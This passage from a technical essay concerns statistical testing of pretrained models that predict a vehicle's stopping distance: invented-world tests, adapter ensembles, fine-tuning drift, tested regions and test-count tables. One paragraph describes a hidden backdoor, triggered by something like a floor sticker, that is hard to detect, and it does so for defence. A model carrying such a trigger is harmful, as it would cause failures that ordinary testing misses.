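Developers could also use an invented world that no training text could describe. To test a language model that writes world-model programs, they could make up a material on which stopping distance grows with the cube of speed, supply ten measurements and ask for a program. If the program uses the square of speed instead, the model has relied on the familiar law rather than the measurements. Control cases should use the real law and the same number of measurements. If the model writes correct programs for 95 of 100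 ordinary cases but 60 of 100 invented ones, the difference suggests that familiarity accounts for much of its success.

Such a test shows whether the model follows evidence that contradicts its usual predictions. It doesn't measure the model's accuracy on real wet floors, because it includes none. For the floor camera, staff could cover panels with randomly generated patterns, which ensures that the exact images are new. But the network may process them like any other patterned floor, so even these new images may not be unfamiliar to it.

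### Repeated answers and small ensembles

The easiest way to estimate a large model's uncertainty is to ask it the same question many times and measure how much its answers vary. For free text, the developer first has to group answers that mean the same thing. Suppose a language model is asked 20 times and always answers that the vehicle will stop before the barrier. At 95% confidence, the chance that it would give a different answer is below about 14%. That figure describes the model's answers and puts no limit on the chance of a collision. The variation also depends on a "temperature" setting, and at zero the answers may not vary at all.

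Training several large models from scratch is usually too expensive, so developers can keep one model fixed and train several small additions to it, called *adapters*. A common type changes a weight matrix W to

W + BA

where B and A are much smaller matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. With B of size 4,096 × 8 and A of size 8 × 4,096, each adapter adds only 65,536, or 0.4% as many.

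The members of such an ensemble share almost everything. We can write the error of member i as

eᵢ = b + dᵢ

where b is the error they have in common and dᵢ is the rest. Disagreement measures only the dᵢ. If the pretrained features confuse oil with water, b could be 90 cm while the members differ by 1 cm. A shared pretrained model thus gives the members one more reason to agree than the vehicle's separately trained networks had, so the developer should again use disagreement only to shrink the known region.

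### How further training changes the region

*Fine-tuning*, or training a pretrained model further on a smaller data set, can improve the model on the new task and also change its behavior elsewhere. The documents that Banaei and colleagues inserted made up only 0.135% of the tokens in that training stage, yet they changed the model's predictions for papers outside the set. The effects of earlier training can also fade. Documents inserted in the first 4,000 of about 24,000 updates kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end of the stage. So the developer can't find the new region by adding the fine-tuning data to the old region.

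A model can change a lot between versions with nearly the same name. *Olmo 3* reports that Ai2 trained its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model for another 21 days and released the result as Olmo 3.1. Its score rose by more than 20 points on IFBench, a test of following instructions, and by more than five on AIME, a mathematics competition. A model that changes this much needs new safety tests, because a higher average score can hide new errors in one area.

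The EU summaries won't solve this. A company that modifies another provider's model has to name the original model and describe only the data it used for the modification. A provider that keeps training its own model generally has to update the summary every six months, or sooner after a major change in the data. Neither rule requires anyone to report what the model has become worse at.

The developer should therefore fix the model version, the prompt, the sampling settings and the software that prepares the inputs, and treat any change as a new model. The weights should be stored with a checksum. With a hosted model, the developer depends on the provider to keep the version available and unchanged. Test data also need protection, because some providers train on what users send them. If the provider trains the next version on the vehicle's held-out stops, those stops can no longer test that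 version fairly.

### Defining the region by its tests

In practice, a *tested region* can replace a known training region. It contains the conditions in which somebody has measured the fixed model's error on fresh data. If the vehicle's 300,000 held-out stops were new to the model, they support the same error limit whether or not its training data are public. The detector then compares each input with the tested stops, and the conditional guarantee works as before.

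The cost depends on how much the mix of stops may change. If w is again the most by which any kind of stop can become more common, the 3/n rule gives the number of error-free tests needed to show an error rate below ε:

n = 3w / ε

Now suppose the developer divides speed into five ranges, wetness into four, load into three, tyre wear into three, floor surface into four types and lighting into three levels. That makes 2,160 combinations. For an ε of 1 in 10,000:

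| What the tests should cover | w | Error-free stops needed | Time at one stop a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mix of stops in the tests | 1 | 30,000 | 3 weeks |
| Any mix up to ten times as heavy on some kinds of stop | 10 | 300,000 | 7 months |
| Any mix of the 2,160 combinations, tested equally often | 2,160 | 64.8 million | 123 years |

The number of dimensions does not affect the first row, so a model that takes camera images can still be tested. It makes the last row infeasible, and one more condition with four values would raise 123 years to almost 500. Even the last row assumes that the stops within each combination are alike in testing and in use. Most developers will have to accept a limit on w, monitor changes in the mix, and restrict the vehicle when those changes are too large.

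Simulated stops are much faster, but Wang and colleagues warn that simulated tests count as evidence only if they cover the relevant operating domain and the evaluating model is independent enough of the system being tested. If the simulator and the vehicle's controller use the same pretrained model, they may make the same mistake. When training data are secret, even models from different companies may have more in common than their users realise.

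A tested region also gives little protection against sabotage. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that someone could plant a *backdoor*, a hidden fault that a particular trigger activates, and make it cryptographically hard to find without knowing the trigger. The trigger might be a small sticker on the floor, which millions of ordinary test stops would never include. If an attacker could influence the inputs, the developer needs an independent safeguard, such as a speed limit that the pretrained model cannot override.

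### Does very broad training leave anything outside?

An optimist could reply that this caution is out of date because almost every situation resembles something in a very large training set. On this view, a model trained on a large share of the world's public video has surely encountered wet floors and sliding wheels, so the conditions missing for the vehicle may be missing only from the developer's own data.

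Some evidence supports part of this. In the OLMo experiment, training on some papers helped with others, which shows that training helps with related material. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* reports that dialogue and writing about relationships had an outsized influence on a model's social reasoning, so a general ability can develop from a particular kind of text. In the cyclone experiment, training on strong storms in one ocean improved forecasts in another.

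But in the same experiment, training on mid-latitude storms with equally low pressure did not help with tropical cyclones. The training data have to resemble the new case in the right way, and nobody can check that when the data are secret. Data about common situations don't guarantee correct predictions either. *World Models* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows video from a driving model in which some parked cars vanish from one frame to the next. The model is too old to be a fair guide to current ones, but parked cars are common in driving videos, so lack of coverage is unlikely to explain the error.

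The vehicle also needs information about how far it travels on this floor with its own brakes and tyres, which public video is unlikely to contain. A model may have learned the general fact that wheels slide on water, but its estimate of that distance could still be wrong by 90 cm.

The guarantee still needs an error rate for situations inside the training data, even if the optimist is right that nothing is outside it. Broad training is a good reason to expect a low error rate, and the model may do better in tests because of it, but proving that rate takes just as many tests. The vehicle's missing corner still requires the same 3,000 test stops. The developer can use them to test both a pretrained model and `stopping_net`, and find out whether broad training helps in that corner.
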